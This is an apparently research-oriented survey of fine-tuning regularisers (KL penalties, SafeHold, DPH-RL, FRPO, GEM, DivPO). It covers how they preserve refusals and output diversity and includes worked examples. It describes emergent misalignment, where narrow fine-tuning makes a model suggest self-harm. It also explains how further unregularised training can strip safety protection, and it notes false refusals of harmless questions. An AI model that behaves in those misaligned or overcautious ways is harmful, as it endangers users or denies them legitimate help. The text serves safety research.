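loss = cross-entropy on the new data + λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here λ has the same role as β in RLHF, and the reference is the model before the new fine-tuning. The provider can also mix refusals or other examples of good behavior into the new data, or limit how far the weights or internal activations can move. The token-wise constraint of Qi and colleagues is similar to the KL penalty but mainly protects the start of the response.

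A KL penalty can itself produce the leakage pattern. Suppose the new data always answers a kind of harmful request that the reference answers 5% of the time. If each response is a simple choice between answering, with probability p, and refusing, the loss is

−ln p + λ × [p ln(p/0.05) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.95)]

The value of p that minimises it depends on λ:

| Penalty strength λ | Probability of answering | Greedy response |
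|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | answers |
| 1 | 0.40 | refuses |
| 10 | 0.11 | refuses |

At λ = 1, the model passes a greedy test perfectly but answers 40% of the time when sampled, so a provider who chose λ with greedy tests would use too weak a penalty. No finite penalty holds the probability of answering at 5%, because the penalty has no gradient at the reference and the new data always pushes the probability away from it.

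Mixing refusals into the training data has a similar limit. If the data contains nine refusals for each harmful answer to the same kind of request, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the harmful answer 10% of the time. Networks generalise across requests and rarely fit such proportions exactly, so these figures only indicate what the objectives favour.

A KL penalty on the customer's data also covers only the prompts in that data. If they are all about tax law, the penalty doesn't directly measure how far the fine-tuned model's responses to malware requests have moved from the reference model's. It helps preserve refusals of those requests only to the extent that staying close to the reference model on tax questions also limits changes elsewhere.

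Tian and colleagues address this with SafeHold, which adds eight fixed safety prompts, chosen by the provider, to the training. On these prompts, SafeHold trains the model on complete refusals and penalizes departures from the safety-tuned model's probabilities for all possible first tokens. If the refusal token's probability fell from 0.95 to 0.55, the loss would rise even though it would still be the most likely token.

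The share of harmful requests that models answered was, on average, 72 percentage points lower with SafeHold than with unprotected fine-tuning. False refusals on XSTest averaged 2.7%, and the SafeHold models solved more programming problems than the unprotected ones. Using both parts of the method worked better than using either alone in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, which fits the finding that a refusal can fail after its opening.

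### Emergent misalignment as a test

Damage from fine-tuning is harder to prevent with regularisation when it appears on prompts unlike any in the training data. In *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misbehave on a much wider range of prompts. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when someone asks an everyday question about their life.

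*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of preventing this. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers in four areas (code, law, medicine and security), then asked it eight unrelated questions, each in three formats. A language model judged whether the answers were misaligned or incoherent.

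Kaczér and colleagues used a KL penalty with λ = 0.1. Another penalty applied to the squared distance between the activations of the new and original models. Two other methods encouraged bad behaviour during training so that training would change the weights less in that direction. One added a *persona vector*, a pattern of activity associated with "evil" responses, to the model's activations. The other used an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction to act as an evil assistant. Both were removed after training.

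They also tried mixing in 5% of ordinary, well-behaved examples, chosen either at random or by a rule. The rule favoured examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the aligned model did.

The first three columns of results below are averages over the four areas. The third shows how often the model gave bad answers in the area it was trained on, which Kaczér and colleagues used to check that regularisation hadn't blocked the new training. The last two show accuracy on two harmless tasks, algebra with swapped operator meanings and questions in Faroese.

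| Method | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Incoherent, unrelated questions | Misaligned, trained area | Swapped operators | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| Activation distance | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% | 39.5% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 43.0% |
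| Random mixing | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% | 40.9% |
| Selected mixing | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty nearly eliminated the wider misalignment and kept the answers coherent, but it roughly halved how much the model learned in the trained area. The model learned nothing on the swapped operators. Kaczér and colleagues attribute this to how far the new task is from the model's existing behaviour.

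That can't be the whole explanation if the code weights the two terms as the formula does. Even if the reference model gives the correct token a probability of only one in 10,000, the loss at λ = 0.1 is lowest when the new model gives it a probability of about 0.89. Either training stopped far from that minimum or the penalty was stronger in practice than in the formula. The Faroese result also shows that a penalty doesn't always prevent a model from learning unfamiliar material.

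Limiting the activation distance had almost no effect, good or bad. The penalty was probably too weak to constrain the model, so the experiment doesn't show that a stronger limit would fail.

Selected mixing had the best overall balance in the 7B model, and Kaczér and colleagues recommend it. The case for it is weaker in the 32B model, where the same 5% of selected examples left 4.5% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 2.8% for the KL penalty and 0.6% for the persona vector. Mixing in more examples reduced the 4.5% further. Most of these results come from single runs, and Fraser and colleagues' experience suggests treating them with caution, but the differences between the strongest and weakest methods are large.

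The ranking changed when Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a 3B model school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without regularisation and to 88% with a KL penalty of 0.1, but fell to 61% with a penalty of 1.0. The persona vector, which had been very effective in supervised fine-tuning, left accuracy at 66% in its weaker setting and cut it to 38% in its stronger one. Mixing in well-behaved examples did no clear harm to accuracy.

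These experiments don't show whether refusals survived, because the test questions were open-ended and mostly called for an ordinary answer. Selected mixing also excluded refusals, since including them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. A provider worried about harmful requests would need to test the model on them separately.

Repeated sampling is also useful for detecting emergent misalignment. The model trained on insecure code without regularisation gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only 4% of the time, so a test using greedy decoding could easily have missed the problem.

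The protection may also last only as long as the KL penalty is applied. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a small amount of further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. A customer who can download the regularised model could therefore undo the protection.

### Choosing the reference

A KL penalty pulls a model towards all of the reference model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Kaczér and colleagues only presume that their original model is aligned. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the model with ordinary safety tuning reached 81.5% accuracy after fine-tuning on harmless sentiment data, compared with 92.9% for the Booster model. Huang and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model had learned to refuse harmless questions. If so, a KL penalty towards that model during later training would have helped preserve the fault.

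Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless medical question 60% of the time, and every example in the new data answers such questions. With λ = 1 and the same two-way choice as before, the loss is lowest when the new model still refuses 27% of the time. If the new data contains no such questions, no term in the loss directly trains the model to stop refusing them. A provider should correct false refusals in the reference model before using it, or leave the affected prompts out of the penalty.

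The same caution applies to training on a model's own answers, which indirectly keeps it close to the reference. Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in Dolly and Alpaca with Llama's own. Fine-tuning on these made the model far less harmful than fine-tuning on the originals, and one epoch on the Dolly questions left it slightly safer than it had been before fine-tuning. But a model's own answers include its false refusals, unless someone filters them out.

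Developers who fine-tune in several rounds also have to decide whether to update the reference. In the earlier example with λ = 10, the probability of answering the harmful request rises from 5% to 11%. If the developer makes the new model the reference for the next round and the data pushes in the same direction, the probability rises to 18%, and after a third round to 25%. Greedy decoding still produces a refusal after every round. If the original safety-tuned model remains the reference, the loss is lowest at 11% in every round.

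## Regularisers that preserve several modes

The usual reverse KL penalty does little to restore an acceptable answer once a model has stopped producing it. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposed DPH-RL (diversity-preserving hybrid reinforcement learning), which directly penalises the loss of such answers.

Researchers designed some of these regularisers to fix a common side effect of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Accuracy on a single attempt rises, but *pass@k* often falls, sometimes below that of the original model. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It follows the same formula as the chance of seeing at least one harmful response in k samples. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries adds almost nothing to its single-attempt accuracy, but the model has a 92% chance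 of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

### Rehearsing the original model's answers

Before training, DPH-RL draws eight answers to each prompt from the original model. Prompts with at least six correct answers for Llama, or seven for Qwen, go into a "near-perfect" set. DPH-RL then draws one more answer to each of these prompts and keeps the prompt only if that answer is also correct. The remaining prompts form an exploration set.

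On exploration prompts, training maximises the reward with no penalty. On near-perfect prompts, there is no reward, and the loss is the model's divergence from the original model, multiplied by a weight η.

With forward KL, that divergence is the average of log [π_ref(y) / π(y)] over the original model's answers, so the stored answers are enough to estimate it. Since π_ref is fixed, training can only affect the −log π(y) term for each stored answer, which is the ordinary SFT loss. In effect, the model keeps training on its own earlier correct answers while it learns to solve harder problems. If it stops producing one of those answers, the loss on that answer rises, but a reverse-KL estimate would not change because it uses only the trained model's current outputs.

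Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric alternative that compares each distribution with the average of the two. If u is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), the loss for a stored answer is

½ [u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2)]

The JS loss is zero when the answer has kept its original probability (u = 1) and rises to only 0.35 as that probability approaches zero, whereas the forward-KL loss grows without limit. Forward KL also pushes up the log-probability of a stored answer with a constant force of 1, even after the model has memorised it. The JS force is zero at u = 1, peaks at about 0.12 as the answer becomes rarer, and falls to 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times rarer than it was originally. JS is therefore gentler and less prone to memorisation, but it does little to restore an answer that has almost disappeared.

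### Single attempts and many attempts

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries. They tested it on Bird, which matches the training data, on Spider, which covers other databases, and on six sets of mathematics problems unrelated to the training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The mathematics column shows average pass@k, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the test.

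| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, greedy | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

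On Bird, reverse KL preserved about as much coverage as DPH-RL. DPH-RL's advantage appears on unfamiliar data and is largest in mathematics, where the reverse-KL model did worse than the model with no penalty. Li and colleagues write that DPH-RL surpasses the original model on Bird. This is true with eight attempts, but with sixteen, every trained model in the table solved fewer SQL problems than the original.

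Training on mathematics gave similar results. The average pass@k of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 65.4% to 68.0% with reverse KL and to 70.7% with JS. For Llama, the average fell from 55.1% to 49.6% with reverse KL and to 54.2% with JS.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because DPH-RL also drops the penalty on hard prompts, restricts rehearsal to correct answers and uses a different penalty weight. Raising that weight, η, from 0.01 to 0.2 in the JS version increased coverage on Bird from 68.1% to 72.4%, a much bigger change than the 0.6 points between JS and reverse KL. When Li and colleagues removed the split between prompts and used all of them for both rehearsal and exploration, coverage on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model's, but greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO's.

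The paper recommends the JS version with rehearsal only on prompts that the original model answered correctly in all eight samples, which were 692 of 8,958. This setup reached 61.4% greedy accuracy and 73.5% coverage on Bird. It needs the initial round of sampling but doesn't run the reference model during training. It can only rehearse problems the original model could already solve, so it offers little on tasks where that model rarely produces correct answers.

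### An experiment in which reverse KL did better

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found the opposite ranking. Their method, FRPO, keeps the reverse KL but changes how training assigns the penalty to tokens. GRPO usually charges each token for its own departure from the reference. An early token also determines which tokens can follow, so FRPO charges it for later departures too:

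weight of token t = GRPO advantage − β Σ log [π(yⱼ) / π_ref(yⱼ)], summed over j ≥ t

The GRPO advantage measures how much better a response scored than others to the same prompt. In one set of Qwen3-1.7B runs, Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL within this scheme. With sixteen attempts per problem, reverse KL did better on five of six mathematics tests, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%) and the 2024 AIME (32.2% against 22.3%). Forward KL did better on the sixth, the 2025 AIME (18.9% against 11.8%). They suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

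DPH-RL estimates forward KL from stored answers by the original model, while FRPO estimates it from answers by the model being trained, so their results conflict less than they appear to. If the probability of a helpful refusal had fallen from 0.1 to 0.001, the refusal would appear in about one in a thousand of FRPO's samples. It would then trigger a very large correction, but most batches would contain no sign that it was missing. A stored copy of the refusal would supply a steady signal. The FRPO result is therefore good evidence against estimating forward KL from the trained model's own samples, at least for a model of this size, but weak evidence against rehearsal.

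Other implementation details had effects at least as large as the direction of the KL divergence. When Yao and colleagues subtracted a rough average from the reverse-KL estimate, which should have reduced bias towards one kind of update, MATH500 coverage fell from 84.8% to 68.3%. Switching from the usual token penalty to FRPO, which also uses reverse KL, raised coverage on the 2025 AIME from 22.0% to 45.2% in a 30-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 50.9% to 42.2% in a 4-billion-parameter model.

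### Penalty strength and the scale of the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues object to choosing a KL direction in order to keep more modes. In their analysis, the direction determines which family of distributions contains the optimum, but how many modes that optimum covers depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how differences in reward compare with differences in reference probability.

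The three-response example allows a check. With a forward-KL penalty in place of the reverse one, the best policy is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table compares the two optima.

| β | Reward of B | Penalty | A (curt refusal) | B (helpful refusal) | C (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Reverse KL | 0.833 | 0.167 | 0.00003 |
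| 0.1 | 1 | Forward KL | 0.802 | 0.160 | 0.038 |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | Reverse KL | 0.999 | 0.001 | about 10⁻²² |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | Forward KL | 0.974 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

When the refusals earn equal rewards, the forward and reverse KL penalties both leave their ratio at 5 to 1. When the rewards differ slightly and the penalty is weak, the forward-KL optimum favours the curt refusal by 54 to 1, compared with 742 to 1 under reverse KL. The helpful refusal still appears less than 2% of the time under forward KL, so GX-Chen and colleagues are right that forward KL doesn't guarantee coverage.

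For safety, though, the direction of the KL divergence matters more than their argument implies. At β = 0.1, the probability of compliance is 3.8% under forward KL, over a thousand times higher than under reverse KL, and sixteen samples would include at least one compliant answer 46% of the time. Forward KL penalises the model for dropping any answer the reference model used to give, including harmful ones. DPH-RL avoids this problem on mathematics by rehearsing only correct answers. A version for refusals would need a store of responses that someone had checked for safety.

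Setting the strength sensibly is hard because the same β has different effects on different prompts. Dymetman suggests choosing the share of acceptable outputs, μ, and calculating β from it. If the reference gives an acceptable output with probability A, and rewards are 1 or 0, then

β = 1 / [ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A)]

In the example, the reference model refuses 60% of the time, so a refusal rate of 99% requires β = 0.24. For a prompt that the reference model refuses 5% of the time, the same rate requires β = 0.13. A developer can estimate A by sampling the reference model, but would have to use a different penalty for each prompt or accept refusal rates that differ across prompts.

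### Changing the rewards to equalise good answers

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose leaves the penalty alone and adjusts the rewards. They call it mode-anchored reward augmentation. The developer sets a reward threshold above which a response counts as good. Among the good responses in a batch, the method picks as an anchor, z, the one that the reference model finds most probable. Every good response y then receives the reward

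r(z) + β ln [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)]

and responses below the threshold keep the reward they had. The extra term exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor. In the formula for the optimum, π_ref(y) cancels, and all good responses become equally probable.

Suppose the curt refusal has a reward of 1, the helpful refusal has a reward of 0.9, and β is 0.1. With the threshold at 0.9, the curt refusal is the anchor and the helpful refusal's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln 5, or 1.16. At the optimum, each refusal has a probability of 0.50, compared with 0.93 for the curt refusal and 0.07 for the helpful one under the ordinary penalty. The probability of compliance falls slightly, to 0.00002, because its reward is below the threshold and is not adjusted.

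GX-Chen and colleagues report that this improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. It worked with either forward or reverse KL in cases where the plain penalty failed with both.

The method relies heavily on the threshold. If compliance with a borderline request scored just above it, the optimum would make compliance as common as refusal. A faulty reward model can also score a bad response above the threshold, and the adjustment is largest for responses that the reference model would almost never write. If the reference model would produce a nonsense response once in ten billion tries and the reward model scored it above the threshold, its new reward would be about 3.2. Training would probably never sample that response, but the example shows that the adjustment removes some of the protection the reference model provides. The method also equalises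 the probability of individual responses, so a type of refusal with many possible wordings would get more probability than a type with few.

### Why direction matters when the target is out of reach

When a network can't represent its target, the direction of the divergence determines which compromise it settles on.

Dymetman built a small case in which every quantity can be calculated exactly. An output is a sequence of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and it is correct if the first digit equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The policy chooses each digit based only on the one before it, so it picks the last digit without access to the first.

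With a reverse-KL penalty at β = 0.2, this policy put 97% of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, 000, 111 and 222, which it can get right by repeating a digit. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on 000 alone. The policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL kept probability on all nine correct sequences, but only about 39% of its outputs were correct, barely above the initial 35%.

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, looked for compromises between these extremes. Their target is the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers. Reverse KL doesn't work directly with this target, because it is infinite for any policy that gives a wrong answer any probability. Forward KL does work, as do the α-divergences, which range from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL as α approaches 1.

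Training samples from the current model and gives each answer a score:

(p(y)/π(y))¹⁻ᵅ − 1

Here p is the filtered model. A wrong answer has p = 0 and always scores −1. A correct answer scores more the rarer it has become relative to the target. In the three-response example, the target gives the curt refusal 0.833 and the helpful one 0.167. Suppose training has narrowed the policy to 0.98 for the curt refusal and 0.01 for each of the other two responses:

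| α | Curt refusal | Helpful refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | −0.15 | 15.7 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.11 | 7.2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | 3.1 | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.0002 | 0.003 | −1 |

At α = 0.999, the two refusals score almost the same, and training mostly penalises compliance, much like ordinary reinforcement learning. At low α, sampling the helpful refusal just once causes a large update in its favour. Such updates make training unstable, so Kruszewski and colleagues cap the score at 10. They also have to estimate how often the reference model is correct on each prompt.

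The experiments used mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A model with 7 billion parameters made 256 attempts at each of 200 theorems. With α = 0.25, it solved more theorems within 256 attempts than any alternative tested and was more accurate on single attempts than the original model. With α = 0.999, it roughly matched GRPO's single-attempt accuracy and usually kept more coverage. No setting was best at every number of attempts.

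GRPO and the α = 0.999 model gained accuracy by making many theorems of medium difficulty easy, but they stopped solving some theorems that the original model could prove. On one theorem, ordinary GRPO produced sixteen identical proofs. With α = 0.25, fewer theorems became easy and only three became unsolvable. GRPO with a strong reverse-KL penalty gave similar results on this measure, which again suggests that making a KL penalty stronger can partly substitute for changing its direction.

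Li and colleagues also tried α-divergences in DPH-RL, though their convention for α is reversed. As they moved towards forward KL, coverage with sixteen attempts rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider, with little change in greedy accuracy. The trade-off can therefore be much milder in practice than in Dymetman's example.

### Separate weights for entropy and closeness

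The reverse-KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The entropy H(π) rewards spreading probability out, and the remaining sum penalises responses that the reference finds improbable. The usual penalty gives both the same weight, β. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell give entropy its own weight, α (unrelated to the α of the divergences). The optimum becomes

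π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

When α equals β, this is the standard optimum. When α is larger than β, the exponent on π_ref falls below one, which flattens the reference model's distribution.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the exponent is one half. The square roots of 0.5 and 0.1 are 0.707 and 0.316, so the ratio of curt to helpful refusals falls from 5:1 to 2.2:1. Their probabilities change from 0.83 and 0.17 to about 0.69 and 0.31. The probability of compliance is still near 0.00003, because the difference in reward lowers it by a factor of e¹⁰ relative to the refusals.

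Raising the standard optimum for β to the power β/α and rescaling gives exactly this optimum. This is the same as applying a temperature of α/β (2 in the example) to whole responses. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so it can make a response go wrong halfway through. Slocum and colleagues report that their method trades off diversity and quality better than raising the sampling temperature does. Their models also solved more hard problems under repeated sampling and expressed a wider range of social views.

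Whether flattening increases compliance depends on which standard policy it is compared with. At α = β = 0.1, compliance was already about 0.00003, so the extra variety among refusals comes with no increase in compliance. At α = β = 0.05, compliance would have been about one in 700 million, and raising α to 0.1 increases it to 0.00003. Flattening also favours all responses to which the reference model assigns low probability. Unless the reward is reliably low for incoherent text, a response that the reference model would produce once in a million tries gets a far larger relative boost than an ordinary one.

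### Rewarding rare outcomes

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a remedy called *inverse probability scaling*, which divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. Common outcomes no longer receive more total credit just because the model produces them more often. The training software estimates the probability from the group of responses that GRPO samples for each prompt.

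Suppose a group of sixteen responses contains thirteen curt refusals and three helpful ones, all with a reward of 1. Ordinary GRPO makes no update because the rewards are equal. Scaling divides each reward by its outcome's share of the group, so each curt refusal gets 16/13, or about 1.2, and each helpful one gets 16/3, or about 5.3. The average is 2, so training lowers the probability of the curt refusal and raises that of the helpful one. It settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward, which here means half each.

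The researchers tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with several valid solutions each. After GRPO, the model found 16% of the valid solutions to the causal puzzles, 32% for the spatial ones and 10% for the logical ones. With scaling, it found 44%, 90% and 61%. Scaling also helped a model trained to propose drug molecules find more good candidates, 1,580 instead of 418 in one test. On the causal puzzles, the model found between 18% and 44% of the valid solutions depending on the group size and the limits on the scaling, and larger groups weren't consistently better.

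Probabilities proportional to reward are a poor target for refusals unless harmful answers get a reward of exactly zero. If two refusals each get 1 and compliance gets 0.2, the target has the model comply 9% of the time. With the original rewards of 1, 1 and 0, adding 1 to all three would raise compliance from zero to 20%, though it wouldn't affect ordinary reinforcement learning. Preference-trained reward models determine only the differences between scores, so a developer would first have to decide which score counts as zero. A KL penalty can change the balance between refusal and compliance, but then the result again depends on the penalty's strength.

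The method also needs a rule for which responses count as the same outcome. In free text, all sixteen responses usually differ in wording, so each has an estimated probability of 1/16. All the rewards then grow by the same factor, which GRPO's normalisation cancels. For refusals, a classifier would have to sort responses into types first. A type that never appears in the group gets no boost, so the method can't restore a mode that has already disappeared. It also doesn't apply directly to PPO, which usually relies on value estimates from a separate network.

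*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which changes how DPO's training pairs are chosen but leaves the loss unchanged. It samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. Standard DPO would pair the best response with the worst. DivPO instead uses the most unusual of the high-scoring responses as the preferred one and the most typical of the low-scoring responses as the rejected one. "Unusual" can mean improbable under the model, containing rare words, or judged different by a language model.

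Lanchantin and colleagues prompted models to generate random fictional people, each with a name, a birthplace and a job. More than 10% of the people generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were named Astrid. Averaged over the three attributes, the best DivPO version was up to 30% more diverse than the original model and 46% more diverse than one trained with DPO on fresh samples. Its outputs also got higher reward model scores than those of the DPO version. On a second task, choosing keywords for a story, they report a 75% gain in diversity with similar quality.

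DivPO needs a fairly large pool of responses; the story task used 100 per prompt. The width of the bands sets how much quality the developer can give up. On harmful requests, DivPO could pair an unusual refusal with the most typical harmful answer and leave rare harmful answers out of training, even though repeated sampling eventually finds them. A developer could avoid this by applying the diversity rule only to preferred responses and choosing rejected ones by how harmful they are.

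### Keeping entropy during supervised fine-tuning

Since much of the narrowing in models such as Olmo 3 happens during SFT, a regulariser that acts only in later stages may have little left to preserve. The simplest change to SFT is to subtract λ times the entropy from the cross-entropy loss. If every demonstration opens with "Sorry", and the model can choose only between "Sorry", "Sure" and "That", cross-entropy alone pushes the probability of "Sorry" towards 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when "Sorry" has a probability of 0.84 and the other two have 0.08 each. The entropy term treats those two alike, although "That" could begin another refusal and "Sure" could begin a harmful answer.

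*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a more selective method called GEM. The paper connects it to minimising the reverse KL from the model to the data with an entropy bonus. If the bonus has weight γ, the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ p_data(y)^(1/(1 + γ))

If 90% of the refusals in the data are curt and 10% are helpful, then with γ = 1 the model gives them 75% and 25% of the time. A response that never occurs in the data keeps probability zero, because zero raised to a positive power is zero. At this optimum, the bonus therefore broadens the choice among demonstrated responses without adding harmful ones. It also can't create a second kind of refusal if the data contains only one. A real training run stops short of the optimum, so the model keeps some variety from pretraining, which may include harmful answers.

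In tests on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, GEM performed about as well as ordinary SFT on downstream tasks and produced more varied outputs. The extra variety improved results on chat and code when the researchers sampled several responses and selected among them. Training took about as much compute as with cross-entropy.

### Tests on mathematics, writing and refusals

The evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from tasks where a wrong answer does little harm.

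| Method | Tasks in the main experiments |
|---|---|
| DPH-RL | database queries, mathematics |
| FRPO | mathematics |
| α-divergence training | formal proofs |
| Mode-anchored rewards | language tasks, molecules |
| Separate entropy weight | problem solving, range of views |
| Inverse probability scaling | puzzles with several solutions, molecules |
| DivPO | fictional people, story keywords |
| GEM | chat, code |

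None of the results described for these methods measures refusals of harmful requests. The penalties that protect refusals during later fine-tuning were tested on such requests, but they were meant to stop harmful answers from returning, and a model can pass those tests by giving the same stock refusal every time.

Success at mathematics may not carry over to safety tuning, because a wrong proof among 256 attempts wastes only computing time. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that their method follows the checker less strictly in exchange for diversity, and that this could be more worrying when developers use the method to align a model's behaviour. The paper on inverse probability scaling also warns that preserving diversity can preserve undesirable modes if the reward doesn't penalise them enough.

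A useful experiment would train a model on the same safety data with and without one of these regularisers, then sample each harmful prompt many times at the temperature intended for deployment. It would need to report each prompt's harmful mass and the diversity of the safe responses alone. DPH-RL would be a reasonable method to try first, since its store of rehearsed answers can exclude anything harmful. But the eight-out-of-eight rule would need tightening, because a prompt with a harmful mass of 5% passes all eight checks 66% of the time. The stored refusals would still be safe, but the prompt would leave the exploration set, where the reward would have trained the model to stop complying.
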